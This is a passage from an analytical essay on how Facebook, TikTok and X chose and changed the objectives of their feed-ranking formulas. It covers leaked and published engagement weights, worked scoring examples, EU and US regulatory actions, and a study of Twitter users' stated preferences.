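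In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, replied to the newspaper's whole series. He called it "just plain false" that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research, and accused the Journal of selecting quotations to make complex questions look simple. He argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting one doesn't show indifference. He also said that research on social media and well-being was young and unsettled, and that it would be more worrying if Facebook didn't study these problems at all.

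In the memo *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook told staff that research on well-being had largely driven the 2018 change and that the company had kept refining the formula since. It conceded that people had become more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views. But it said that polarization had fallen in several countries where many people used social media, and that misinformation also spread on messaging apps that don't rank content. The company denied profiting from polarization and said that hate speech had fallen to about 0.05% of what people viewed.

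These replies are persuasive against the claim that Facebook caused political polarization, but the company's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded hostile posts and that publishers and political parties had noticed. The hate speech figure isn't evidence against the narrower claim, because an attack on a political opponent can be hostile without breaking any rule. Clegg's point about trade-offs is reasonable in general and may apply to onward sharing, but it is harder to apply to the angry reaction, where the company found no loss of activity.

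Facebook (2021) had already said in written answers to the US Senate that it did not judge its teams by any single metric and would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. Stepanov's memo is in tension with this, since it treated a material loss of MSI as enough to stop a launch.

### What Meta says the feed is for now

Meta's stated goal has since become broader. In its explanation of feed ranking, as of 2026, Meta says it wants people to see posts from "the people, interests, and ideas" they find valuable, including posts from people they don't know. This is closer to helping people find relevant content, the goal Zuckerberg gave up in 2018, than to bringing friends and family together.

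Meta lists more than 100 prediction models for posts from friends, groups and pages that a user follows. Some predict whether the user will say in a survey that a post was "worth your time". A predicted angry reaction now lowers a post's position, so its weight has gone from five points to below zero. But Meta's most-used predictions still include how many further comments a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it, and the list also includes onward shares. Meta publishes no weights, so outsiders can't tell how much these comment and share predictions count.

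For several years Meta also deliberately reduced the amount of news and political content people saw. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) examines the effects of this policy. In October 2026 Meta began inviting users to describe in writing what they want in their feeds, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). Bell's *Don't like your Facebook feed?* (2026) adds that Meta will follow such requests "within reason". Like YouTube's surveys, the prompts give the recommender users' stated preferences, and Meta decides how much weight to give them.

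### Why correction took so long

The quantity Facebook measured changed roughly as planned for about a year, although the formula only slowed the fall in comments. This doesn't show that the interactions became more meaningful, and surveys from summer 2018 suggest that the feed did not improve for many people. Much else changed too, including publishers' traffic and, according to some political parties, the tone of their campaigns.

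Managers at YouTube overlooked the problem with views because the metric was rising, but many people noticed the problem with Facebook's formula. Before launch, an employee warned about the risk of controversial posts. Surveys showed dissatisfaction within months, and BuzzFeed and political parties complained directly to Facebook. The critics lacked the authority to change the formula, and executives wanted evidence that a correction would not reduce engagement.

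The angry reaction kept a positive weight for about two years and eight months after the launch. Facebook took a little over two years to stop using predicted onward sharing to rank civic and health posts, and more than three and a half years to begin expanding its tests on political content. Its own managers made all these decisions, and Zuckerberg personally made the one on onward sharing. The press published the weights in September 2021, a year after Facebook had set the weight for "angry" to zero, so outside pressure over the formula itself can't explain that correction.

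## TikTok: the objective in a leaked internal explainer

In December 2021, three months after the press published Facebook's point values, the New York Times described an internal document from TikTok, the short-video app then wholly owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Engineers in Beijing wrote the document, "TikTok Algo 101", to explain the recommender to nontechnical colleagues. An employee gave it to the newspaper because they were disturbed that TikTok was distributing videos that could encourage self-harm. TikTok confirmed the document was authentic, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

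The Facebook documents contained the actual weights. TikTok's explainer gives a formula without them, so it shows what the recommender counted but not how heavily it weighted each one.

### From daily users to four kinds of value

The engineers described adding daily active users, the people who open the app on a given day, as the company's "ultimate goal". Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is to keep you* quotes the Times as reporting that TikTok had chosen to optimize two related metrics, retention and time spent, to reach that goal. The engineers therefore believed that raising these two proxies would increase the number of daily users.

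The two proxies, time spent and days of use, can conflict. Someone who watches for five hours on Sunday and then deletes the app adds more time than someone who watches for ten minutes every day that week, or 70 minutes in total, but the daily viewer adds seven days of use instead of one.

A flowchart in the document traces both proxies back to things the recommender can influence more directly. These include likes, comments and other interactions, as well as video quality, which the engineers judged by how often creators upload and whether they can make money. The Times also listed four aims for the algorithm: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. The first two probably mean what a viewer gets from a video now and whether she keeps coming back. Creator value fits the part of the flowchart about uploads and earnings. Published accounts of the document don't define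 platform value or explain which aim takes priority when they conflict, for example when a new creator needs an audience but viewers would prefer a famous one.

### The formula

In simplified form, TikTok's formula for scoring a video for a given user is

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

This is a value model like Facebook's, with four terms. The Times did not define the symbols, but *What Makes TikTok Tick* offers a plausible reading. P(like) and P(comment) are the predicted probabilities that the user will like the video and comment on it. E(playtime) is her expected watch time, and P(play) is the probability that she will play the video. Each V is the value TikTok places on that action, or on each unit of playtime. TikTok videos start automatically, so a "play" presumably requires something more, such as watching for a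 minimum number of seconds.

Suppose TikTok is choosing between a three-minute story about a disastrous date and a 15-second dance clip. The numbers in this example are invented. A like is worth 10 points, a comment 20 and a play 1. Each second of playtime is worth 0.1 points in the first set of values and 0.02 in the other.

| | Story | Dance clip |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| P(comment) | 0.002 | 0.005 |
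| Expected playtime | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| P(play) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score, first set of values | 0.30 + 0.04 + 4.00 + 0.50 = 4.84 | 1.00 + 0.10 + 1.00 + 0.80 = 2.90 |
| Score, second set of values | 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.64 | 1.00 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.80 = 2.10 |

The story scores higher under the first set, where playtime supplies more than four-fifths of its score, so the recommender behaves much like YouTube's did after 2012. The dance clip scores higher under the second set, where likes supply almost half of its score. The two videos tie when a second of playtime is worth about 0.035 points. Both recommenders would fit the leaked formula, so a reader of the document couldn't tell which one TikTok was running.

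The published formula has no terms for sharing a video, reporting it, pressing "Not interested", or what users say in surveys. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm* does list shares among the signals in the document. Because the formula is simplified, the real system may have included all four.

Earlier in 2021, The Wall Street Journal had tried to work out TikTok's priorities from outside the company. It created more than 100 automated accounts with invented ages, locations and interests, and TikTok identified most of those interests in less than two hours. The reporters concluded that TikTok gave the most weight to time spent watching, repeat viewings and pauses. However, this kind of test can't isolate the values in the formula. The feed would respond strongly to what an account watched whether TikTok placed a high value on playtime or used it mainly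 to predict what a person would like.

### Boredom and repetition

The formula scores one video at a time, but people watch many in a row. In the 40 seconds the user is expected to spend on the story, she could watch four dance clips. Under the first set of values, those would score 4 × 2.90 = 11.6 points in total, more than twice the story's score. That assumes she would enjoy the fourth clip as much as the first, which she might not if they were all alike.

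TikTok's engineers reasoned that a user who saw only one type of video would get bored and leave, even if each video suited her taste. Popular Science reports that they proposed a daily limit on videos with the same tags and considered mixing in videos the user might not ordinarily see. *What Makes TikTok Tick* describes the limit as a possible penalty on categories the user has already watched that day.

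If the penalty halved the story's score because the user had already watched several stories, the score would fall from 4.84 to 2.42, below the dance clip's 2.90. The order would change even though the four values and all the predictions stayed the same.

The engineers also proposed the opposite adjustment, raising the scores of videos by creators the user had watched before, on the theory that the user was more likely to engage with their work. The two adjustments can conflict. TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* describes how its writer discovered a storyteller through the app and watched dozens of her videos. TikTok then sometimes showed him five or six in one session, which was too many even for a fan.

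This helps explain why TikTok didn't just maximize expected watch time for each video. Always showing a user the video she would watch longest may mean showing her too many of the same kind, and TikTok wanted her to return the next day. Likes and comments may also matter to creators, who supply the feed's videos, although the published accounts don't give this as the reason TikTok included them in the objective.

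The system also penalized videos that asked viewers to like them. Creators have a reason to ask when likes earn points, but a like given on request is weaker evidence that the viewer enjoyed the video. Facebook demoted "engagement bait" for the same reason. The remedies for boredom are still aimed at keeping people on the app. If someone in distress never tires of sad videos, a penalty designed to prevent boredom may not apply, and a daily limit on one tag may not stop similar videos with other tags.

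### An ordinary recommender, or a design for compulsion?

Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the Times, called the recommendation engine "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". In an email quoted by FlowingData (2021), he said the document gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions. He attributed the company's advantage to huge volumes of data, highly engaged users, and a setting where people are happy to let an algorithm choose for them.

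TikTok's format helps produce that data. A user watching 15-second videos can react to far more of them in an hour than someone watching ten-minute ones. Joshua Tucker, who studies social media at New York University, told Popular Science that TikTok had also solved an "inventory issue". Facebook and Twitter had long shown people mainly posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, whereas TikTok could try out videos by anyone from the start.

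Inverse, however, concluded from the same document that ByteDance wanted to keep everyone "compulsively scrolling indefinitely", which many people would call addiction. Guillaume Chaslot, a data scientist who reviewed the Journal's experiment, said the algorithm could find the content a person is "vulnerable to", which isn't necessarily what that person enjoys most. One of the Journal's accounts started with a general interest in politics and ended up with videos about election conspiracies and QAnon. TikTok objected that real users, unlike these accounts, have diverse interests.

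McAuley and the critics can both be right, because McAuley was assessing the method and the critics were assessing the aim. A standard value model with abundant data could be very good at keeping people watching against their better judgement. The document is good evidence that TikTok wanted people to stay longer and come back, but much weaker evidence of compulsion, because a person may return every day to an app she enjoys. To tell enjoyment from compulsion, TikTok would need to know whether users were glad they had watched, which nothing in the published formula measures.

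Users' own behaviour also makes it harder to assign blame. In his paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan rejects the choice between algorithms pushing people into "rabbit holes" and people going there naturally. He adds that researchers lack the methods and access to explain fully how users and algorithms influence each other.

### Who sets the values in the United States

TikTok USDS Joint Venture has operated TikTok in the United States since January 2026. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of the American app or face a ban, mainly because officials feared that the Chinese government could get Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the venture. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX hold 15% each, and smaller investors own the rest, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC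 Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Americans hold most of the seven board seats, and TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, holds another.

The venture has the final say on content moderation. It also promises to "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and to keep the algorithm in Oracle's cloud. But ByteDance still owns the algorithm's intellectual property and licenses a copy to the venture, according to a Legis1 summary of research for Congress. TikTok's global business keeps advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the United States. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the announcement gave too little information to judge whether the algorithm was separate enough to satisfy the law.

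The promise to retrain the algorithm doesn't settle who chooses the objective, because retraining changes only the predictions in the leaked formula, the terms marked P and E. A model retrained on American data alone might lower its estimate of the dance clip's chance of a like from 0.10 to 0.08, but a like would still be worth 10 points and a second of playtime 0.1 unless somebody also changed those values. The venture could therefore replace every prediction model and still pursue ByteDance's objective. It could also keep the models and change the objective by editing four numbers, if its licence allows that.

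The licence is not public. Its terms might forbid the American company from changing parts of the underlying algorithm, as an article in Tech Policy Press points out. In May, Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to Adam Presser, who runs the venture, asking for a copy of the licence. He also asked whether ByteDance licensed any ranking functions, which functions it still controlled, and whether the venture would retrain the whole core system or only parts of it. Markey asked for answers by 18 June, but Presser does not appear to have published any.

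The senator also doubted that inspecting the code would reveal manipulation. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, and a Justice Department official had earlier cited an Oracle estimate that a review would take three years. Even a complete review might miss a subtle adjustment, because companies normally change what their feeds favour as part of doing business.

The Trump administration takes a more favourable view. The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a legal opinion issued in July, concludes that the venture functions independently of ByteDance and is revising the app's "most critical software component". It therefore finds that a ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applies. Its account of how the venture operates relies on a letter from the venture's lawyer. The opinion covers ownership and data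 security, but doesn't discuss daily users, time spent or the values in the ranking formula.

On paper, the venture operates the recommender for Americans. A September 2025 executive order, quoted by the Office of Senator Markey, places "the operation of the algorithms and code" under the venture's control. No public document establishes who sets the recommender's objective or whether the venture has changed it. The venture may have had little reason to change it, since its stated mandate is mostly about security. ByteDance still runs TikTok in the rest of the world.

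### Europe's case against the design

European regulators have gone further than American ones in challenging what the recommender is designed to do. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and take reasonable, effective steps to reduce them. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. It objected to features such as infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos and could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

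Further preliminary findings in July concerned the protection of minors. In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explained that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content. This can harm people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, and the Commission considers minors and vulnerable adults especially at risk.

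Suppose a teenager lingers on a video about loneliness, and the model raises her expected playtime for similar videos from 15 seconds to 30. At 0.1 points per second, the leaked formula scores each of those videos 1.5 points higher, so more of them reach her feed. If she watches those too, her viewing reinforces the prediction. This can happen without anyone at TikTok wanting her to see sad videos.

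According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials said the accusation was European regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. They also said TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, but the company had not analysed them properly or introduced adequate safeguards. For example, a user who presses "Not interested" under a weight-loss video may still get more videos on the subject, according to *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (Loupia, 2026).

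The case may not force TikTok to change the objective. TikTok could make users take breaks, or limit how many videos about sadness appear in a row, without changing any of the values in the formula. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) argues for binding rules instead of quick fixes. It draws on two Amnesty International studies, which documented the feed leading children who engaged with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content.

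The Commission issued all three sets of findings as preliminary, and none appears to have led to a final decision by mid-November 2026. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

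### How little the results reveal

TikTok had grown to more than 1 billion monthly users by 2021, and Legis1 reports 82 million daily users in the United States. But nobody has published a comparison between this formula and another one, so it's unclear how much the choice of objective contributed to this growth. The short format and the supply of videos from strangers could also explain much of it.

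Evidence about side effects is equally incomplete. The Journal's accounts and Amnesty's research show that the feed can concentrate on harmful material, but not how many users this happens to or whether different values would have prevented it. TikTok's risk assessments suggest that the company noticed at least part of the problem. The people who drew public attention to it included the employee who leaked the document, journalists, campaigners and bereaved parents.

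It is impossible to calculate how long correction has taken, because TikTok hasn't said when it introduced the formula or how its values have changed since. Almost five years passed between the leak and the Commission's finding on rabbit holes. The American transfer happened sooner, but Congress ordered it out of concern about China and did not ask for a different objective. Managers at Netflix, YouTube and Facebook decided for themselves when to change what the recommender rewarded, whereas TikTok's managers may have to do so on a regulator's order.

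## X publishes its ranking weights and keeps changing them

X, known as Twitter until 2023, published the numbers in its ranking formula in 2023 and again in 2026, whereas TikTok's leaked formula had none. X's owner, Elon Musk, often announces changes to the recommender himself. Outsiders can therefore compare what Musk said he wanted with the weights the company used and with what its staff later said had gone wrong.

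### A reply worth 150 likes

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the company published part of its recommender's code in March 2023. The ranking model at the time predicted 15 kinds of engagement with each post, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that explains the code. In the list that Social Media Today took from the company's documentation, the chance that the user would reply and the author would then engage with the reply had a weight of 75, while a like had a weight of 0.5.

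If a user had a 1% chance of getting into such an exchange, that added 0.01 × 75 = 0.75 points to the post's score, more than the 0.5 points from a like she was certain to give. A friendly conversation and a quarrel counted the same, as with Facebook's 30-point comments.

Sources disagree on how much a reply counted if the post's author ignored it. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, values such a reply at 27 retweets. *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives it a weight of 13.5, equal to 27 likes. The company may have changed the weight between the two accounts, or someone may have mixed up likes and retweets. User reports counted heavily against a post, with a weight of about −369 according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, from the newsletter helloai.

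### "Unregretted user-seconds"

In 2023 Musk said that Twitter would want to optimize for "unregretted true human user minutes", Gizmodo reported, and he later switched from minutes to seconds. This measure counts the time people spend on the platform, excluding time they wish they had spent elsewhere. An hour of arguing that a user regrets would therefore add nothing, even if it produced many replies.

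This resembles YouTube's valued watch time, but YouTube surveys viewers to decide which time to count, while X has published no method for measuring regret. In a 2023 poll, Musk asked users how their feeds compared with six months earlier. Gizmodo reports that 49.5% chose better, 15.9% the same and 38.2% worse. These figures add up to more than 100%, and people who answer Musk's polls are not a representative sample of X's users.

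X instead published total time, which includes the hours users regretted. *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter* (Robison, 2024) reports that in January 2024 Musk announced "incredible usage growth" with a graph showing an average of 360.7 billion user-seconds a day. That is about 100 million hours a day, a tenth of what YouTube had reached in 2016.

A year later Musk described the difference between the two measures. In posts quoted by Social Media Today, he wrote, "Our goal is to maximize unregretted user-seconds", and complained that negativity was increasing user time but not unregretted time. He promised a change that would promote more informative and entertaining posts. Owners rarely describe proxy drift on their own platforms this plainly, but his remedy still depended on guessing which posts people would regret.

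### One transformer and the same weighted sum

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code of a new recommender within seven days, and to do so again every four weeks with notes on what had changed. X released the code on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The next update that X's documentation describes came on 15 May, about 16 weeks later.

The old system relied on hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are inputs designed by engineers, such as how often two people interact. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules of thumb. The new system, Phoenix, uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. X adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's AI company, xAI.

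Phoenix first finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. One network turns the user's characteristics and history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for every post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and retrieves the posts with the highest totals. It then combines these with recent posts from accounts the user follows. The transformer uses what the user has liked, replied to and shared to predict how likely they are to take each action on each post. X designed it so that the predictions for a post don't depend on which other posts are in the batch.

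Engineers therefore no longer specify which facts about a user matter, but they still decide how much a reply counts in the ranking. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale had assumed after the January release that the hand-tuned weighted sum was gone, then found it in the May code with 22 weighted actions. Neither release included the weights themselves.

### The weights of August and December

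On 13 August 2026 X published much more of the code, this time with the weights. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, X said it wanted people to be able to judge "whether the system is fair". Shadowbanning means limiting the reach of someone's posts without telling them. X also added a page called "Under the Hood", where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing how the ranking system has affected their posts and account. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, adds that some researchers, whom X did not name, saw the code before its release.

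In the August code, copying a post's link had the largest positive weight, 20, while a like had 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which examines that code in detail, gives both figures, as does a Business Insider reporter cited by Social Media Today. The December figures below are less certain because they come from a single outside reader who reviews each release with an AI model's help.

| Action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
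|---|---|---|
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

(The December weight for a reply is an inference from the value of a reply between mutual followers, which had stayed at 20.)

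X strengthened the penalty for "not interested" in four steps, to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and then −55.72. The first two steps were increases of exactly 10%, and the last was about 5%. These round percentages suggest that someone was making small changes to the weight and checking the results, although software could do that too.

The table is easy to misread because only the ratios between weights matter. X raised the weight on "not interested" from 2.2 to 2.8 times the weight on a copied link. But it raised the weight on likes by a larger proportion, so "not interested" fell from 86 to 79 times the weight on a like.

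### One post's score in August and December

Suppose a user follows someone who has posted a long complaint about airline fees. The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out viewing time and several minor actions.

| Action | Predicted probability | Points in August | Points in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.04 | 0.0200 | 0.0283 |
| Reply | 0.004 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Copying the link | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
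| Click | 0.05 | 0.0200 | 0.0137 |
| "Not interested" | 0.001 | −0.0432 | −0.0557 |
| Report | 0.00002 | −0.0047 | −0.0047 |
| Score | | 0.0321 | 0.0216 |

The score falls by a third, although the post and the predictions are the same. A photograph of a dog might have a 6% chance of a like, a 0.01% chance of "not interested", and no other predicted actions. It would score 0.0257 in August, below the complaint, and 0.0369 in December, well above it.

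In August the four positive actions each contribute the same number of points, although their weights range from 0.4 to 20. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that one reason given in the code for this spread is that rare actions need large weights to have any effect on a score. A larger weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that X values an action more.

The formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will report or like a post, not the number of reports or likes the post has already received. Many readers of the August code missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and concluded that one report cancelled out 468 likes. In the example, the chance of a report is one in 50,000, which lowers the score by less than a quarter of what the likes add. X added a long comment to the code to correct the mistake. Coordinated reporting may still hurt a post in other ways, for example by changing the data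 the model learns from or by alerting moderators.

The weighted sum is also not the final score. In the August code, X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from one she does. Further posts by the same author count for less, with multipliers of 1, 0.625, 0.4375 and about 0.34 for the first four. These fit the formula

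multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of the author's posts already ranked higher. X also lifts one little-seen post by a small account to around the 15th or 16th place in the feed. If a post's negative points outweigh its positive ones, X squeezes its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post. The airline complaint would end up there in August if its chance of "not interested" rose from 0.10% to about 0.17%, and in December at about 0.14%. So X had removed the hand-built inputs to its predictions, but plenty of hand-written rules still applied to the results.

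### A "complete overhaul" and a small tweak

In June 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a since-deleted post that X felt more aggressive and more like Reddit than ever, and that the algorithm encouraged this. Musk replied, "We need a complete overhaul of the algorithm", according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, also thought the recommender needed rethinking. Roboin describes prototypes that would let users adjust their feeds with sliders or written prompts.

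On 13 July Bier announced "a small tweak". X had noticed that the algorithm was missing data about mutual followers, people who follow each other. Users therefore saw their friends less often in their replies, which made the reply section feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". Bier said the change would show people's posts to more of their mutual followers and help groups form around shared interests.

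The announcement drew complaints that X was fixing something that should never have broken. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, argued that following an account is an explicit request to see its posts. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* noted that X used to have a Communities section for people with shared interests. A report quoted in Birchtree's *X is a platform built for combat (they say they're fixing it)* said that Bier had not explained how the data went missing. According to LatestLY's *X 'For You' Algorithm Affected by 'Significant Bug'*, Musk had earlier announced a similar fault, a "significant bug" that showed users too few posts from accounts they followed, and promised to fix it by the next day. Both faults changed what people saw without anyone choosing a different objective.

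In the August code, the boost adds 15 to the weight on a reply to an original post by a mutual follower, raising it from 5 to 20. If the user and the author of the airline complaint follow each other, the post gains 0.004 × 15 = 0.06 points, and its August score almost triples, from 0.032 to 0.092. The boost adds almost nothing to a mutual follower's post if the user is unlikely to reply to it.

The following month, after he had left the job, Bier gave a fuller explanation in response to a study of the feed. He said the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts designed to make them angry). 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that X had known that angry replies led to more ragebait. Bier said X had therefore given the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts. The published code instead adds 15 to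 the weight, which makes it four times as large.

This change is an indirect way to reduce ragebait. The reply weight for strangers' posts is still 5, so those posts rank lower only because friends' posts now rank higher. An angry reply to a friend now counts four times as much as before. Facebook's multipliers for close connections had the same weakness.

According to the same outside reader of the code, X began building a more direct remedy in November. The remedy labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and the code describes ranking those posts without the corresponding predictions. If X labelled the airline complaint as reply bait, the complaint would lose its 0.02 points for replies, plus the extra 0.06 if a mutual follower had written it.

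### From replies to reading time

By October, Musk was again talking about time, saying that X was developing models to better predict how long people would view a post and whether they would finish reading it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported his comments and called the effect on users' feeds uncertain.

A better prediction can reorder a feed even if every weight stays the same. In August, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004, compared with 20 for a copied link. At that weight, 20 predicted seconds would add 0.08 points, as much as the four positive actions in the example combined. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against relying on this arithmetic, because the model may rescale its estimates of viewing time before X applies the weight. If it doesn't, viewing time already had a large influence on the ranking, and errors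 in predicting it mattered more than the small weight suggests.

The December code also included a prediction of whether someone would finish a video, but its weight was zero, so it did not yet affect the feed.

Reading time is closer than replies to the user-seconds Musk wanted to maximize, but it doesn't measure whether users regret the time they spent. People may read an infuriating thread to the end and regret it.

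### What the published code leaves out

The most important omission is what the transformer has learned. Its predictions come from records of users' behaviour, which X has not released. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave much more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. In May, X released a small trained model that outsiders can run, but it has only two layers and does not rank the live feed. A reader of the code therefore knows that a reply has a weight of 5 but not which posts the model predicts people will reply to.

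The computer scientist John Thickstun made a similar objection in January, when creators were already turning the first release into advice on how to reach more people. "They can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released," he said, as Dataconomy reports. X answered part of this objection by adding the weights to its August release. But *What's missing*, a guide to that release, lists much that X still withheld, including the instructions it gives the AI model that labels posts, the advertising auction and the way it assembles each user's history. X had also put the dummy value 9.99 in place of several thresholds for judging how serious a problem is.

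Some features in the public code may not be running. The code for the reply-bait labels, for example, lacks the final switch, which is in the ranking formula. In early December X was checking the labels of the top 200 candidates for each feed, so it was probably using them, but nobody outside the company could confirm this.

Publishing code also doesn't prove that the live system runs it. The documentation X released in May lists mutual-follow data among the information the recommender collects for each request. Two months later, Bier said this data was missing from the algorithm. Perhaps the system collected the data but the ranking ignored it, or the live version differed from the public one. A reader of the May documentation would have thought X already took friendships into account.

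For the same reason, the code can't settle the accusations, discussed in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, that X favours posts by Musk or his allies. Academic studies of X's feed, such as the work covered in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), are a better guide to what people see. But after Musk took over, Twitter dismissed its algorithmic transparency team and closed off most of the access that outside researchers had used.

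### Fast changes and missing results

X said what each change was for, but it hasn't published test results for the mutual-follower boost, the stronger penalty for "not interested" or the new models of reading time, so it is unclear whether any of the measured quantities moved as planned in 2026. X may not measure unregretted user-seconds at all. None of the published weights applies to regret or survey answers, although the August code reserves a place in the feed for a survey.

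The best documented side effect is ragebait. Bier, X's former head of product, named the reply predictor as the main cause. Musk had complained about negativity in January 2025, and Bier says X knew about the angry replies, but Musk called for an overhaul only after a well-known user complained in public.

X announced the boost within about three weeks of that complaint, far faster than Facebook dealt with its angry reactions. The delay is much longer if counted from when the objective went into service, since Twitter was already rewarding replies heavily in March 2023, more than three years before the boost. It did replace the whole ranking system in the meantime. The boost came a year and a half after Musk's remarks on negativity. Musk and his managers made all these decisions, and no regulator appears to have ordered any of them.

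Changing a weight every few weeks also makes it harder for X to trace a slow effect, such as users giving up on the platform, to any one change. The August code can withhold a fixed share of posts from viewers as an experiment, but X had set that share to zero.

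## What happens when researchers change the ranking objective

X has published its ranking weights but not the results of changing them. Outside researchers have run their own experiments, mostly without a platform's help. Some ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records or reorders posts before the user sees them. Others pay people to switch between settings the platform already offers.

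Many of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers or posts vary. If the values follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 SD moves a case from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, while a shift of 0.03 SD moves it to about the 51st.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). One set held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other held the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, as in a chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

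The tweets chosen for engagement were 0.24 SD more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to the reader's political opponents. They were also angrier, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. After reading them, participants felt worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own.

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see more like it. Engagement-ranked tweets scored 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than tweets in the chronological feed, but the political ones scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking increased the company's measure, time spent on the site, even though it showed people political tweets they said they wanted less.

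Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed that ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it, then kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed.

However, hostility fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and fewer tweets came from political opponents. For example, a Democrat who rejects insults from Republicans but enjoys insults from Democrats would get a feed with fewer insults, nearly all of them aimed at Republicans.

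The team found a partial remedy. Many tweets had tied scores, and breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side greatly reduced it without adding tweets from the reader's own side. But this gives the ranking a second aim that users hadn't asked for, so someone has to decide that hostility is bad even when readers like it.

The simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them already selected for engagement, so it may have had few civil tweets from opponents to show. A platform could draw on far more. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Because the study captured feeds at one moment, it cannot show whether any change in people's feelings about their opponents lasted.

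### Values in the feed and values in the survey

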